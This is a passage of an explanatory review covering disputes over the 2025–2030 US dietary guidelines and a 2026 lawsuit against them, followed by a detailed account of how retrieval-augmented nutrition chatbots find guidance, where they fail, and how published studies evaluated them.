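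According to the table of what the government accepted from the committee, it adopted 14 of the 56 recommendations in full, 12 in part and 30 not at all. Some of the 30 had little to do with nutrition science, such as research into what to call a food group and the use of interactive technology to adapt the guidelines to the person. The guidelines' website has since offered a link to an AI chatbot, however. The serious disagreements concern fat and animal protein. The government rejected advice to replace butter with vegetable oils, to choose low-fat dairy and to shift protein from meat towards beans, peas and lentils.

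Critics object that people who follow the new advice on fat can exceed the guidelines' own limit on saturated fat. That limit, 10% of calories, is about 22 grams a day on a 2,000-calorie diet. The Harvard school calculates that a cup of whole milk (5 grams), full-fat Greek yogurt (6) and an ounce of cheddar (6), which make up the three daily servings of dairy, contain 17 grams in total. A tablespoon of butter adds 7 and brings the total to 24, before any meat. With olive oil (2 grams) instead of butter and lentils (almost none) instead of meat, the total would be 19, so the limit is achievable, but only for someone who makes choices that the guidelines don't spell out. A chatbot could therefore plan a day that meets every serving goal and exceeds the saturated fat limit. According to Consultant360, the American Heart Association worries that the advice on red meat and salt could lead people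 past the recommended limits, and still encourages low-fat dairy.

Max Peterson, a doctor at Washington University in St. Louis whom HHS quotes, disputes that full-fat dairy is a risk, saying that current research does not clearly link it to heart disease. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. The government now treats minimally processed foods as the default and requires strong causal evidence, ideally from randomised trials, before it recommends a highly processed food instead. CSPI objects that red meat, butter and full-fat dairy are favoured by default, while advice to cut back on them has to meet the higher standard. Diet trials long enough to measure heart attacks are difficult and expensive, so the side that has to prove its case will often be unable to.

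The evidence for the new protein range is stronger for some people than for others. Stuart Phillips of McMaster University, who studies muscle, supports the range and finds the case strongest for older adults, people who train regularly and people losing weight. He rejects the claim that earlier guidelines left Americans deficient. Hu sees no data to justify a substantial increase for the general population, and points out that people who eat more animal protein also tend to eat more saturated fat. The American Society for Nutrition's *Authors review the evidence behind updated protein guidance* (July 2026) announced a paper in the society's journal that takes a middle position. The paper supports the range for weight management in people with overweight or obesity but finds too little evidence to recommend it for everyone. Donald Layman, who co-wrote the government's protein review, replies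 that about three-quarters of Americans are overweight or obese, so the guidelines should be for them.

Layman has also disclosed fees from the National Cattlemen's Beef Association and the National Dairy Council. CSPI counts seven of the nine reviewers with ties to companies or industries that stand to gain, and the government's opponents in court count eight. The reviewers' own disclosures fit the lower number if only commercial ties count, since one of the other two reported nothing and the other reported only advisory roles with bodies such as the World Health Organization. Such ties are a reason to want the open process that this edition lacked, though they don't make the reviews wrong.

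### The lawsuit

On 19 August 2026 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a non-profit that promotes plant-based diets, sued HHS and USDA over that process in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. In *Physicians Sue Government to Withdraw Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026), the group argues that the nine reviewers were in effect a secret advisory panel. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such panels to work in the open and free of inappropriate influence from special interests. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *HHS and USDA Face New Legal Challenge Over 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines* (2026), the suit also relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The group wants the court to order the agencies to withdraw the guidelines, write new ones through a lawful process and release the reviewers' documents.

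The group's record in earlier suits is mixed. It reports that a court found violations of the advisory committee law in a case over the 2000 edition (Robertson, 2000, *Physicians Committee for Resp. Medicine v. Glickman*). Courts have dismissed two challenges to the guidelines' content. In 2011 a judge of the same Washington court dismissed one, holding that courts could not review the guidelines under the Administrative Procedure Act (van Laack, 2011, *DC District Court Holds that Dietary Guidelines Are Not Subject to Judicial Review*). A Californian court dismissed the other, over the 2020 edition (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). The complaint about the secret panel therefore looks like the stronger part of the new suit.

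The case appears to be still pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling, and the guidelines remain in force. If the court ordered their withdrawal, a chatbot's protein goal would immediately stop being official advice, but the 0.8-gram reference intake would not change because a different body sets it. A developer who has recorded the issuer of each passage could update the chatbot in minutes.

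### What "correct" means when the source is contested

If a user asks what the US guidelines recommend for protein, a chatbot should answer 1.2 to 1.6 grams per kilogram of body weight per day. If the user asks "How much protein should I eat?", giving only that range would present a disputed policy as personal advice. The chatbot should also name the source, give the minimum as well as the goal, and mention that the evidence for the higher range is strongest for particular groups.

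Researchers who grade chatbots' answers face the same choice of standard here as with sodium. An answer of 56 grams of protein for the 70-kilogram adult would meet the reference intake but fall short of the January 2026 goal, so a study of guideline adherence needs to state which guideline and edition it used.

The committee, the government and the Harvard critics all favour vegetables, fruit and whole grains, want less added sugar and accept the 10% limit on saturated fat, so a chatbot can give this advice without hedging. It should attribute the disputed advice on butter, full-fat dairy and protein. The developer's choice of additional documents also matters. A chatbot for an American school canteen has to follow the federal guidelines, because federal meal standards depend on them, whereas a heart clinic would probably want the American Heart Association's advice on dairy to come first.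 Either choice is defensible if users can see which documents the answers come from.

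## How a chatbot finds the right guidance and writes an answer from it

Well-labelled passages help only if the software finds the right ones for each question and the model then uses them. Either step can fail, and the user gets a fluent wrong answer in both cases, so developers have to test the search and the writing separately.

### From a question to a handful of passages

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, describe a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system in detail. It answers questions from 300 guidelines of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which average about 9,600 words each. Dietary guidance would go through the same steps:

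1. The software splits each guideline into passages at its headings. It divides any piece longer than 600 tokens (words or parts of words) again, with an overlap of 50 tokens, and merges very short pieces with their neighbours. The 300 guidelines became 10,195 passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, which in the best version was a list of 2,048 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words.
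3. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a list of the same length.
4. The software compares the question's list with the list for every passage and ranks the passages by similarity.
5. It puts the top ten passages into the prompt, with the question and a set of instructions.
6. The language model writes the answer. Its instructions are to use only the supplied text, to keep tables intact and never to make up a link. If the passages contain nothing relevant, it must reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found."

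The usual measure of similarity in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cosine similarity (A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The software calculates A · B by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems scale every list to length 1 beforehand, so they only need to calculate A · B.

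An example with two numbers per list shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the question "can I eat tuna while pregnant?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a general passage on fish (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on eating in pregnancy (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the similarities are:

- general fish passage: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- pregnancy passage: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

The wrong passage ranks first. If the software gives the model only that passage, a pregnant woman may get advice to eat fish regularly with no mention of mercury, which some tuna contains in amounts that can harm a developing baby. Giving the model both passages would solve the problem here, but a real knowledge base may hold a dozen passages on fish, and the others could all rank above the one she needs.

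### Getting the right passage to the top

The simplest fix is to label each passage with its intended population and filter by that label. When a question contains the word "pregnant", the software can then search the pregnancy passages first and rank the fish passage below them. It should still keep advice for the general population further down the list, since much of it also applies in pregnancy.

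Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system in which GPT-5.4 wrote answers from memory and a smaller model compared each claim with passages from European heart guidelines. Over three runs, this check caught 42 of 59 known false claims without a filter and 47 with filters for the guideline and section. However, they set the filters from the section on which they had based each question, which a member of the public could not supply. A dietary chatbot has to infer the filters from the question or a stored user profile, and someone who writes only "can I eat tuna?" triggers no filter.

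Keyword search is another repair. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the question's words that appear in it and gives rare words more weight. For a knowledge base of N passages, of which n contain the word, the weight is:

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

If 600 of 1,000 passages contain "eat" and 10 contain "pregnant", their keyword-search weights are 0.51 and 4.56, so a match on "pregnant" counts about nine times as much as a match on "eat". Keyword search finds exact terms well but misses a passage that mentions only "expectant mothers". A search using embeddings would probably find it.

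The software can combine the two searches by giving each passage 1 / (60 + rank) points from each list and adding them up. In the tuna example, the pregnancy passage is second by embeddings. If it is first by keywords, it gets 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325. If the fish passage is first by embeddings and fourth by keywords, it gets 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320, so the pregnancy passage ranks slightly higher.

A re-ranker then takes the short list and processes the question together with each passage, which captures how they relate better than comparing two ready-made lists. It needs too much computing to run on the whole knowledge base. Lewis and colleagues tested each method on 7,901 questions:

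| Search method | Right passage first | Right passage in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Embeddings only | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both combined | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both combined, then re-ranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Combining the searches slightly reduced how often the right passage ranked first, and the gain came from the re-ranker. A public chatbot would probably score lower, because a language model wrote each test question from the passage that answered it. Searching is harder when people ask about "water pills" and the guideline uses the word "diuretics".

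Re-ranking does not always help. In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the American Diabetes Association's guideline and found that a re-ranker used alone placed the right passages lower on average than embeddings did. The re-ranker favoured long explanatory passages, while the answer was often in a short recommendation or a table. Combining its ranking with the original one worked best, but the test used only 50 questions. Dietary guidelines contain many short lines that each give a single limit, so the same bias could well affect searches of them.

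Better search also improves answers less than one might expect. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026), a test of 1,000 questions about patients' records, a medical re-ranker raised the share of questions with the right passage in the top ten from 46.6% to 60.6%, but correct answers rose only from 44.8% to 48.6%. When the search does fail, answers are much less accurate. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test on unusual medical cases, GPT-5.2 scored 56% with no source, 77% with the document that keyword search ranked first, and 89.8% with the right document.

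### Damaged, missing and conflicting passages

Splitting a guideline into passages damages its tables most. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) examined a long financial document and found that 67.4% of passages containing numbers had no unit when the software cut the text every 800 characters. At 2,000 characters the share was 18.0%, and copying the unit and year rows into each passage cut it to 0.3%. The year was still missing from about 28% of the passages at every size, because the document gave it only once for a table that ran over many pages. A table in dietary guidance could lose the age group in the same way.

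Splitting a table row by row, with the column names attached to each value, also makes it easier to search. In tests reported in *Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Guttal, Magotra and colleagues, 2026), keyword search ranked the right passage first 75.4% of the time with this method, against 36.6% with ordinary splitting. Letting neighbouring passages overlap is a simpler aid. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) found that an overlap of 25% worked best. However, an overlap of a few lines won't include a heading two pages away.

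A developer can check for this damage with a short script that lists every passage containing a number and flags those without a unit, a population or a date. Masimov and colleagues went further, encoding every table by hand and comparing each one with the original. That is a lot of work for four cardiology guidelines, but the nine pages of the US dietary guidelines would take only a day or so.

A gap in the knowledge base is harder to notice because the search always returns something, such as the dairy goal for a question about raw milk. Some developers have the software discard passages below a minimum similarity score. This helps with questions far off the subject, but it can miss passages like the unsuitable one in the tuna example, which scored 0.96.

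The better check is to test the chatbot on a list of real questions, including some the guidance does not cover. The developer marks the uncovered questions in advance, then counts how often the chatbot abstains on them and how often it abstains needlessly on the rest. In *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*, Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues did the marking step for a heart-diet chatbot at Stanford and found explicit guidance for 28 of their 30 questions. Shueh and colleagues included only one unanswerable question among their 50, which is too few to measure abstention.

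Vague questions cause similar trouble even when the guidance exists. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, by Google's Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), a Gemini model chose up to five topics from a medical reference work for each patient case. The right topic was among them in 97.3% of cases about treatment, where the condition was usually known, but in only 56.1% of cases that described undiagnosed symptoms. A user who writes "I went vegan last year and I'm tired all the time" is also describing an undiagnosed symptom. The chatbot could search for each likely cause, or ask the user a question first.

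Giving a chatbot the wrong guideline can do more harm than giving it none. Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave seven Gemini models 630 cases in which the advice had recently changed. With no source, the models' plans matched the new advice 70.9% of the time on average. The revised edition raised this by 15 percentage points, but every model scored lower with the superseded edition or the wrong country's edition than with no source. Another Gemini model marked the plans. In a separate check, its marks agreed exactly with doctors' on 89% of 200 answers, so the general pattern is more certain than the exact figures.

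A developer can find conflicts between passages before users do by listing all those that give a number for the same nutrient and population. A dietitian can then decide which one applies or how to present both. The developer can also ask the chatbot the same question in several wordings and check whether the number changes.

### When the model has the right passage and still gets it wrong

Even with the revised edition in the prompt, the Gemini models missed about one case in seven, partly because a full guideline contains many rules for other patients. A model can also answer from its training instead of the passage. In cases set outside the United States, models without a source used British expressions, such as 999 for an ambulance, but applied American thresholds. A dietary chatbot could likewise name the British guideline but give the American sodium limit.

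A swap test can detect whether a chatbot is answering from the model's memory instead of its knowledge base. The developer changes the adult sodium limit in a test copy of the knowledge base from 2,300 to, say, 2,700 milligrams, then asks the chatbot for the limit. If it still answers 2,300, it is relying on memory and may also miss a real change in the next edition. The drop that Bergamaschi and colleagues saw with outdated editions suggests that current models usually follow the text they are given.

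Model size also affects how well a chatbot uses the passages it retrieves. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the user's device. Its knowledge base held a relevant passage for 96.5% of questions, but the small model made poor use of it. Much larger models did slightly worse with the passages than without them, because they could already answer most of the questions and the extra text interfered. The developers kept retrieval anyway, for safety, local relevance and traceable sources.

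The last common failure is a citation that does not support its sentence. Software can easily check whether the cited page was among the retrieved passages, but checking whether the page supports the claim requires interpreting the text, so developers usually use another language model for that. In the test by Shueh and colleagues, such a checker flagged 16 of 20 unsupported claims and none of 20 supported ones. It answered "uncertain" for three of the four it missed, and the software counted that as a pass. Counting "uncertain" as a failure would have caught 19 of 20, but might also have flagged some supported claims.

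The researchers had planted those errors. On real answers, the checker used by Masimov and colleagues did much worse. Of the 606 claims it flagged, 284 were false, 235 were flagged by mistake, and the rest were correct according to another source or followed a different edition. The software's automatic rewrites of flagged claims introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that remained flagged in the final answers. A dietary chatbot would be safer if it removed flagged sentences or sent them to a dietitian instead of letting the model rewrite them.

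Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers, but this figure leaves out errors the checker missed. A doctor reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had picked the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 across 1,920 answers. The five errors were small departures from the guideline, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of 170. A reader would be unlikely to spot an error that small, and a similar one in dietary advice could change a limit.

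A model can avoid unsupported sentences by selecting lines from the guideline and displaying them unchanged. *SafeLLM* (2026) tested this on National Health Service guidance from Somerset, where the selected lines contained about 65% of the words in the reference answers. The method prevents the model from inventing advice but can still leave out a warning. It would suit a question about the sodium limit much better than a request for a week-long meal plan.

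An answer can also stay close to its source and still be unsafe. Lewis and colleagues found that the retrieved text supported 99.5% of the claims in answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, yet seven clinicians each judged an average of three of its 70 answers unsafe. For GPT-4.1, the average was one.

### Other ways to supply the guidance

For a short document, a developer can skip the search and put the whole text in the prompt. The nine pages of the US guidelines fit easily, and the model then always receives an exception on page 9 along with the goal on page 2. With longer texts, the irrelevant parts make answers less accurate. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that every model they tested did better with condensed excerpts than with full reference articles. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the recommended care in 83.1% of cases with no source and in 96.2% with the right excerpt, though a search won't always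 find the right excerpt. Long texts reduce accuracy most in small models. In *RAG-X* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored lower with the whole guideline in its prompt than with no guideline at all.

Live web search is useful when guidance changes faster than a developer can update a knowledge base, for instance if a court withdrew the current US guidelines. But on recently changed advice, it raised the Gemini models' scores by only 4.6 points, compared with 15 from the revised edition itself, because one search can miss a new edition or return an old one. Limiting the search to official sites keeps out blogs and shops but not the government's own outdated pages. Lewis and colleagues limited Claude Sonnet 4's search to NICE's website, and it performed worse than their retrieval system.

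A developer can also fine-tune the model on specialist examples. Belkhouribchia and Pen say the benefits include more accurate terminology and better answers to specialist questions, but warn that a model trained on few examples may learn them too closely and do worse on anything else. Newer methods that adjust only some of the model's parameters need less computing. However, fine-tuning does not link a number in an answer to the guideline page it came from, and a developer cannot simply delete a number from the model when a new edition of the guideline replaces it.

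The test by Lewis and colleagues included Meditron3-8B, a small model fine-tuned on medical guidelines and papers. The NICE text supported 43% of the claims in Meditron3-8B's answers, compared with about 35% for o4-mini without retrieval and 99.5% for o4-mini with retrieval. This score is biased towards retrieval because it counts a true statement as unsupported if it comes from another source. Even so, retrieval seems better for facts that change, and fine-tuning seems better for teaching habits such as asking about kidney disease before recommending protein.

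### Food databases and knowledge graphs

Questions about amounts need a food database. Embeddings handle numbers badly, and *Nutri-ATLAS* (2026) warns that searching by wording can return foods with similar names but different nutrients. Ordinary and reduced-salt soy sauce, for example, differ in sodium. The paper's method combines similarity in wording with similarity in nutrient content.

The model can also translate the question into a database filter. Požarnik Vavken, Eftimov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems*, using over 32,000 foods in a Slovenian database. For "Which foods have more than 12 g of protein?", the model writes the condition "protein > 12" and the database finds the matches. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of returned foods that match the question with the share of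 all matching foods that were returned. The highest possible score is 1. On questions with up to four conditions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium 3 all scored 0.99 or higher.

On harder questions, such as which chicken products contain more protein than cholesterol, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.45. The filter format could not compare two nutrients or add them up, so a more capable query language would probably have helped more than a better model. When a filter failed, the software searched by food group instead, and then by similarity alone. That is reasonable for someone browsing cheeses, but a filter that excludes peanuts must never be relaxed in this way.

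Developers can also combine a database with guidelines and fixed rules. The review *Generative AI in Precision Nutrition* describes a system that wrote 1,000 smoothie recipes for people with obesity or type 2 diabetes and checked them against limits for calories, fibre, fat and effect on blood sugar. Adherence to the nutritional guidelines was 80.1%, and the recipes most often fell short on fibre. The software already had the limits, so it could have discarded the recipes that missed them.

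A knowledge graph is useful when the answer depends on several facts that don't appear together in any one passage. It stores facts as links, for example that matzo ball soup is low in sugar, that this user has diabetes, and that people with diabetes need food low in sugar. *NG-Router* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that works from such graphs. For each question, the system has to identify which nutrient labels determine whether a food suits a certain user. For a user with diabetes on a high-protein diet, the soup's low-carbohydrate and low-sugar labels count in its favour, and its low-protein label counts against it.

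NG-Router puts each question to four small language models, including GPT-4o-mini, using six prompting methods with each, which gives 24 answers. Another neural network, trained on how well each pairing of model and method did on earlier questions, sets each answer's weight in a vote. The same network estimates how much each item in the graph matters and removes the least important 56% to 70%. Shi and colleagues used three sets of questions: "sparse", where the food has only one relevant label, "standard", and "complex", where some labels favour the food and others don't. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

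| Questions | Best rival method | NG-Router, full graph | NG-Router, trimmed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 49.4 | 49.7 | 75.3 |
| Standard | 86.4 | 89.1 | 97.7 |
| Complex | 82.5 | 86.0 | 92.5 |

Most of the gain came from trimming, which agrees with Bergamaschi and colleagues' finding that excerpts work better than whole articles. On the sparse questions, the weighted vote alone did no better than one model with a plain prompt.

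The system did less well when Shi and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to yes-or-no questions about whether a food was healthy for the user. They report an accuracy of 55% but an F1 of 71. The most likely explanation for the gap is that their accuracy formula counts each wrong answer twice, as a false answer and as a missed one (71 / (71 + 29 + 29) = 55%), which would mean about 71% of the answers were right. By either measure, the system barely beat a simple majority vote, which had an accuracy of 53% and an F1 of 70.

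The correct answers in this benchmark come from fixed rules. For example, a food with more than 200 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams counts as high in sodium, and people with high blood pressure need low-sodium food. The scores therefore measure how well a system finds the relevant rule among distractions, but the rule may still be poor advice for a particular person. The rules cover 16 nutrients but not iodine, selenium or vitamin K, so a chatbot that relied on this graph alone could not warn a vegan about the iodine in seaweed or the selenium in Brazil nuts, or someone on warfarin about the vitamin K in leafy greens.

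## What grounding in guidelines changes in tests

Few researchers have measured whether finding the right passage leads to better answers about food. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans*, a paper on the metabolic disorder phenylketonuria, cites a recent review that found only a limited number of nutrition studies using retrieval or fine-tuning. The fullest comparison of grounded and ungrounded answers to everyday diet questions comes from Parameswaran and colleagues at Stanford.

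### The Stanford heart-diet test

The study came out in October 2025, but the researchers chose their models in May 2024. They started with Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta that a hospital can run on its own computers. The 15,074-word knowledge base contained the American Heart Association's 2021 statement on diet and healthy-eating pages from the Association's website. For each question, the software gave the model the five most similar passages. In the prompt, the researchers instructed the model to cite its sources and to refer the user to a dietitian or medical practitioner if it could not work out an answer from the passages.

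The researchers wrote 30 questions on topics such as cooking oils, sodium, eggs, alcohol, the ketogenic diet and intermittent fasting. They asked each question three times of the grounded model, plain Llama 3-70B, GPT-4o and Perplexity, which searches the live web before answering. Three reviewers marked the answers for appropriateness, which covered relevance, accuracy, tone, completeness and clarity, and for reliability, which meant consistency between repeated answers to the same question.

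| Measure | Llama 3 with guidance | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Harm (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Reliability (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| "Guideline adherence" (0 to 2) | 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| School grade needed to read the answers | 11.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

The two versions of Llama 3 make the fairest comparison because they use the same model. Grounding raised appropriateness by 0.35, but with only 30 questions, the true gain could plausibly be from 0.08 to 0.60. On ten questions, at least one reviewer rejected at least one of the grounded model's three answers, mostly for lack of clarity. For example, when asked about red meat, it recommended whole, unprocessed foods, which didn't answer the question.

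Perplexity also retrieves documents, but from the open web. When the researchers asked it for heart-healthy, high-protein snacks, it cited eight local Yelp pages, a runner's blog and three commercial websites, but nothing from the Heart Association. Its answers were no more appropriate than those of plain Llama 3, which had no documents. The comparison is imperfect because Perplexity runs on a different model, but it suggests that retrieval helps little if nobody has chosen the sources.

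### How much of the gain came from the guideline

The test favoured the grounded model because its knowledge base gave explicit guidance on 28 of the 30 questions and the reviewers marked the answers against guidelines from the same organisation. The public would ask questions outside such a small knowledge base much more often. The two questions it did not cover are too few to show whether the model would refer people to a dietitian or make up an answer when it lacked explicit guidance.

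The grounded model's prompt also included a sample answer, whereas the others were only told to answer as a dietitian and cite the Heart Association. Solomon and Laye found that a longer prompt can by itself greatly improve answers to open questions on sports nutrition. Parameswaran and colleagues did not test plain Llama 3 with the sample answer but without the passages, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the passages and how much from the sample answer.

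All three reviewers co-authored the paper. The paper does not mention hiding from them which system wrote each answer, and the grounded model's list of citations would probably have revealed it. The reviewers agreed well (kappa above 0.70), but people who share an expectation can agree and still be biased.

The Japanese study *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* provides a partial check on the Stanford reviewers' marking of plain Llama 3-70B. Three dietitians marked the model on the same 30 questions and found about 18 answers appropriate and 12 inappropriate. The Stanford reviewers had also classed its answers to 12 questions as inappropriate, so they do not seem to have been unusually harsh.

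The Japanese researchers then fine-tuned the model on 2,481 examples, one for each food in Japan's official food composition tables, and the dietitians accepted 27 of its 30 answers. The tables contain no advice on intermittent fasting or the ketogenic diet, but the training examples also explained how dietitians and obstetricians reason about a case. The model may therefore have learned more about how to give advice than about new facts. Some of the gain at Stanford may likewise have come from the sample answer. The Japanese study did not test retrieval, so it shows only that fine-tuning can produce a gain of similar size.

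An answer earned one point for "guideline adherence" by citing a legitimate guideline and a second if the link worked, whatever it said about diet, so the grounded model's perfect score does not show that its advice followed the guidelines. GPT-4o's 0.15 mostly shows that it rarely provided such links. The grounded model invented at least one link, to a page on protein at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that appears never to have existed, but its score did not drop because it had also cited the Heart Association.

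### What the reviewers counted as harm

The harm scores are the most striking result. Their averages and spread fit a single yes-or-no mark per question. If the answers were scored that way, plain Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 16 questions, GPT-4o to eight, Perplexity to seven and the grounded model to none.

By the researchers' own test, only the difference from plain Llama 3 was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The p-values were 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Perplexity. However, that test assumes that scores vary by about the same amount in every group, and the grounded model's did not vary at all. If the counts above are right, a simpler calculation is possible. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to eight questions on which the grounded model did not, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally safe, each of those eight questions would be like a coin toss, and the chance of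 all eight falling the same way would be:

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008

For Perplexity, with seven questions, it is 0.016, so the differences are probably real by the reviewers' standard. A score of zero is less certain, since a model that gave harmful answers to one question in ten would still give no harmful answers to 30 questions about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.04).

The reviewers used a broad standard that included misleading or incomplete answers. In many of the examples, they objected to firm numbers, such as one egg a day, three meals and two snacks, or 1,600 to 1,700 calories. They said that a recommendation to get 55% to 60% of calories from carbohydrate contradicted the guideline's range of 45% to 60%, although it lies inside that range. The answer that promoted the ketogenic diet for heart health was a more serious error, because the Heart Association cautions that the diet fits poorly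 with its advice.

In their test of vegetarian and vegan questions, Zhou and colleagues marked answers as potentially harmful mostly for the opposite reason, that they were too vague or left out a limit. A model that paraphrases general guidance gives few firm numbers, so it would tend to do well on the Stanford measure and could do badly on Zhou's. Harm scores from the two studies are not comparable.

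Experts also disagree about safety more than about facts. Fatyanosa and colleagues had three nutrition experts score the same 50 model answers. For the main pair of raters, kappa was 0.78 on factual accuracy but only 0.16 on safety, and the three experts' average safety scores differed by as much as 1.72 points on a five-point scale. The raters in the vegetarian and vegan study agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.82, perhaps because the researchers had written down beforehand what a safe answer to each question should contain.

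### Why grounded answers still varied

The grounded model's reliability score was only 0.47, not significantly better than that of plain Llama 3 or Perplexity. Parameswaran and colleagues give the example of its varying answers to the question "How can I reduce sodium in a heart-healthy diet?" The first answer explained that cutting 1,000 milligrams a day helps blood pressure and that most sodium comes from packaged, prepared and restaurant food. The second said that more than 70% comes from these foods and recommended reading labels. The third described the risks of too much sodium but did not mention where it comes from.

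These answers do not contradict each other, but someone who got only the third would not know which foods to cut. Perplexity's answers varied in a more worrying way, first giving a limit of 1,500 milligrams a day for people with heart failure or high blood pressure, then less than 2,000, then less than 2,300 with 1,500 as the ideal for heart failure. The Japanese study wrongly attributes this changing limit to the grounded model. In this example at least, grounding kept the model from giving conflicting limits, but chance still affected which facts it included.

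The researchers had deliberately allowed some of that chance by setting the temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from the most likely next word, to 0.5. They chose this value because the model kept rigidly to the guideline's wording below 0.4 and began to speculate about diet above 0.6. Azimi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their exam study, and with retrieval their models gave nearly identical answers in all five runs (kappa of at least 0.977). Multiple-choice questions leave far less room for variation than dietary advice does, but a developer who wants consistent advice could start by lowering the temperature.

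Grounding also made the answers harder to read, by about two school grades. The model copied long, formal sentences from the Heart Association's guidelines. Parameswaran and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could give a plain-language summary before the technical detail.

### Dietetics examinations with and without retrieval

Testing chatbots on an examination avoids the problem of biased reviewers. Azimi and colleagues reran their 1,050 practice questions for the American dietitians' examination with retrieval from 125 books, articles and guidelines that the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics recommends to candidates. The table compares the results with those of the plain prompt and the repeated-reasoning method, neither of which uses documents.

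| Model (2024) | Plain prompt | With retrieval | Repeated reasoning, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.0% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.8% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

With retrieval, GPT-4o answered about nine more questions correctly out of 1,050, while Claude answered about nine fewer and Gemini about 12 fewer. Asking GPT-4o and Claude to reason helped more than giving them the reference books. GPT-4o's gain came mainly from questions on food service and management. It made more mistakes with retrieval on nutrition care, the part of the examination that covers dietary guidelines and medical diets.

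With retrieval, Gemini's errors on nutrition care rose from about 26 to 36 out of 392. The search sometimes returned irrelevant passages, and Gemini relied on them instead of its own knowledge. On a question about the age at which weight and body mass index peak, it replied that the text was about body mass index but did not contain the answer. In each run with retrieval, Gemini failed to choose any of the four options about 13 times, which is roughly the size of the increase in errors.

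On an examination, a model loses a mark for each of these refusals. A developer of a public chatbot might want the model to decline when its passages don't contain the answer, as the prompt at Stanford asked. But Azimi and colleagues had put relevant information in the knowledge base and the search failed to find it, so a user would have been told, in effect, that there was no guidance when there was.

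### Diet plans for hospital patients

Patients with a chronic disease need more specific guidance than the general public, so grounding could help them more. In *Med-Diet*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a system at Qilu Hospital in China on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025. They added dietary guidelines for 17 diseases from Chinese and international medical societies. The system first identifies a patient's conditions, then writes a plan using a fixed template that covers overall principles, a detailed day of meals and safety precautions.

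Specialists rated plans that the systems wrote from the records of 79 real patients, scoring them from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written each one. Med-Diet averaged 4.13, plain DeepSeek-R1 3.64, GPT-4o about 3.4 and Llama 3.3-70B 3.04. The half-point gap between Med-Diet and plain DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than its margin of error, which is about 0.05 either way.

It is less clear that the guidelines caused the gap. The template alone would make a plan look more complete and usable, and the researchers did not test it without the guidelines. Med-Diet's lead over DeepSeek-R1 was largest for whether the specialist would recommend the plan (0.70) and for practicality (0.48), both of which a template could easily improve, and smallest for personalisation (0.39).

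The specialists also agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.29 for the 70 patients with common diseases, 0.17 for the three with rare diseases and 0.12 for the six with several conditions that call for conflicting diets. On average, the panel preferred Med-Diet's plans, but a single specialist's rating is weak evidence of whether a particular plan was good.

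Two nutritionists also wrote plans for nine of the patients, first on their own and a week later with Med-Diet's draft to edit. Their median time fell from 17.5 to 13 minutes, and three clinical experts rated the assisted plans higher for accuracy and practicality. Some of the time saved may have come from remembering the patients from the week before, though.

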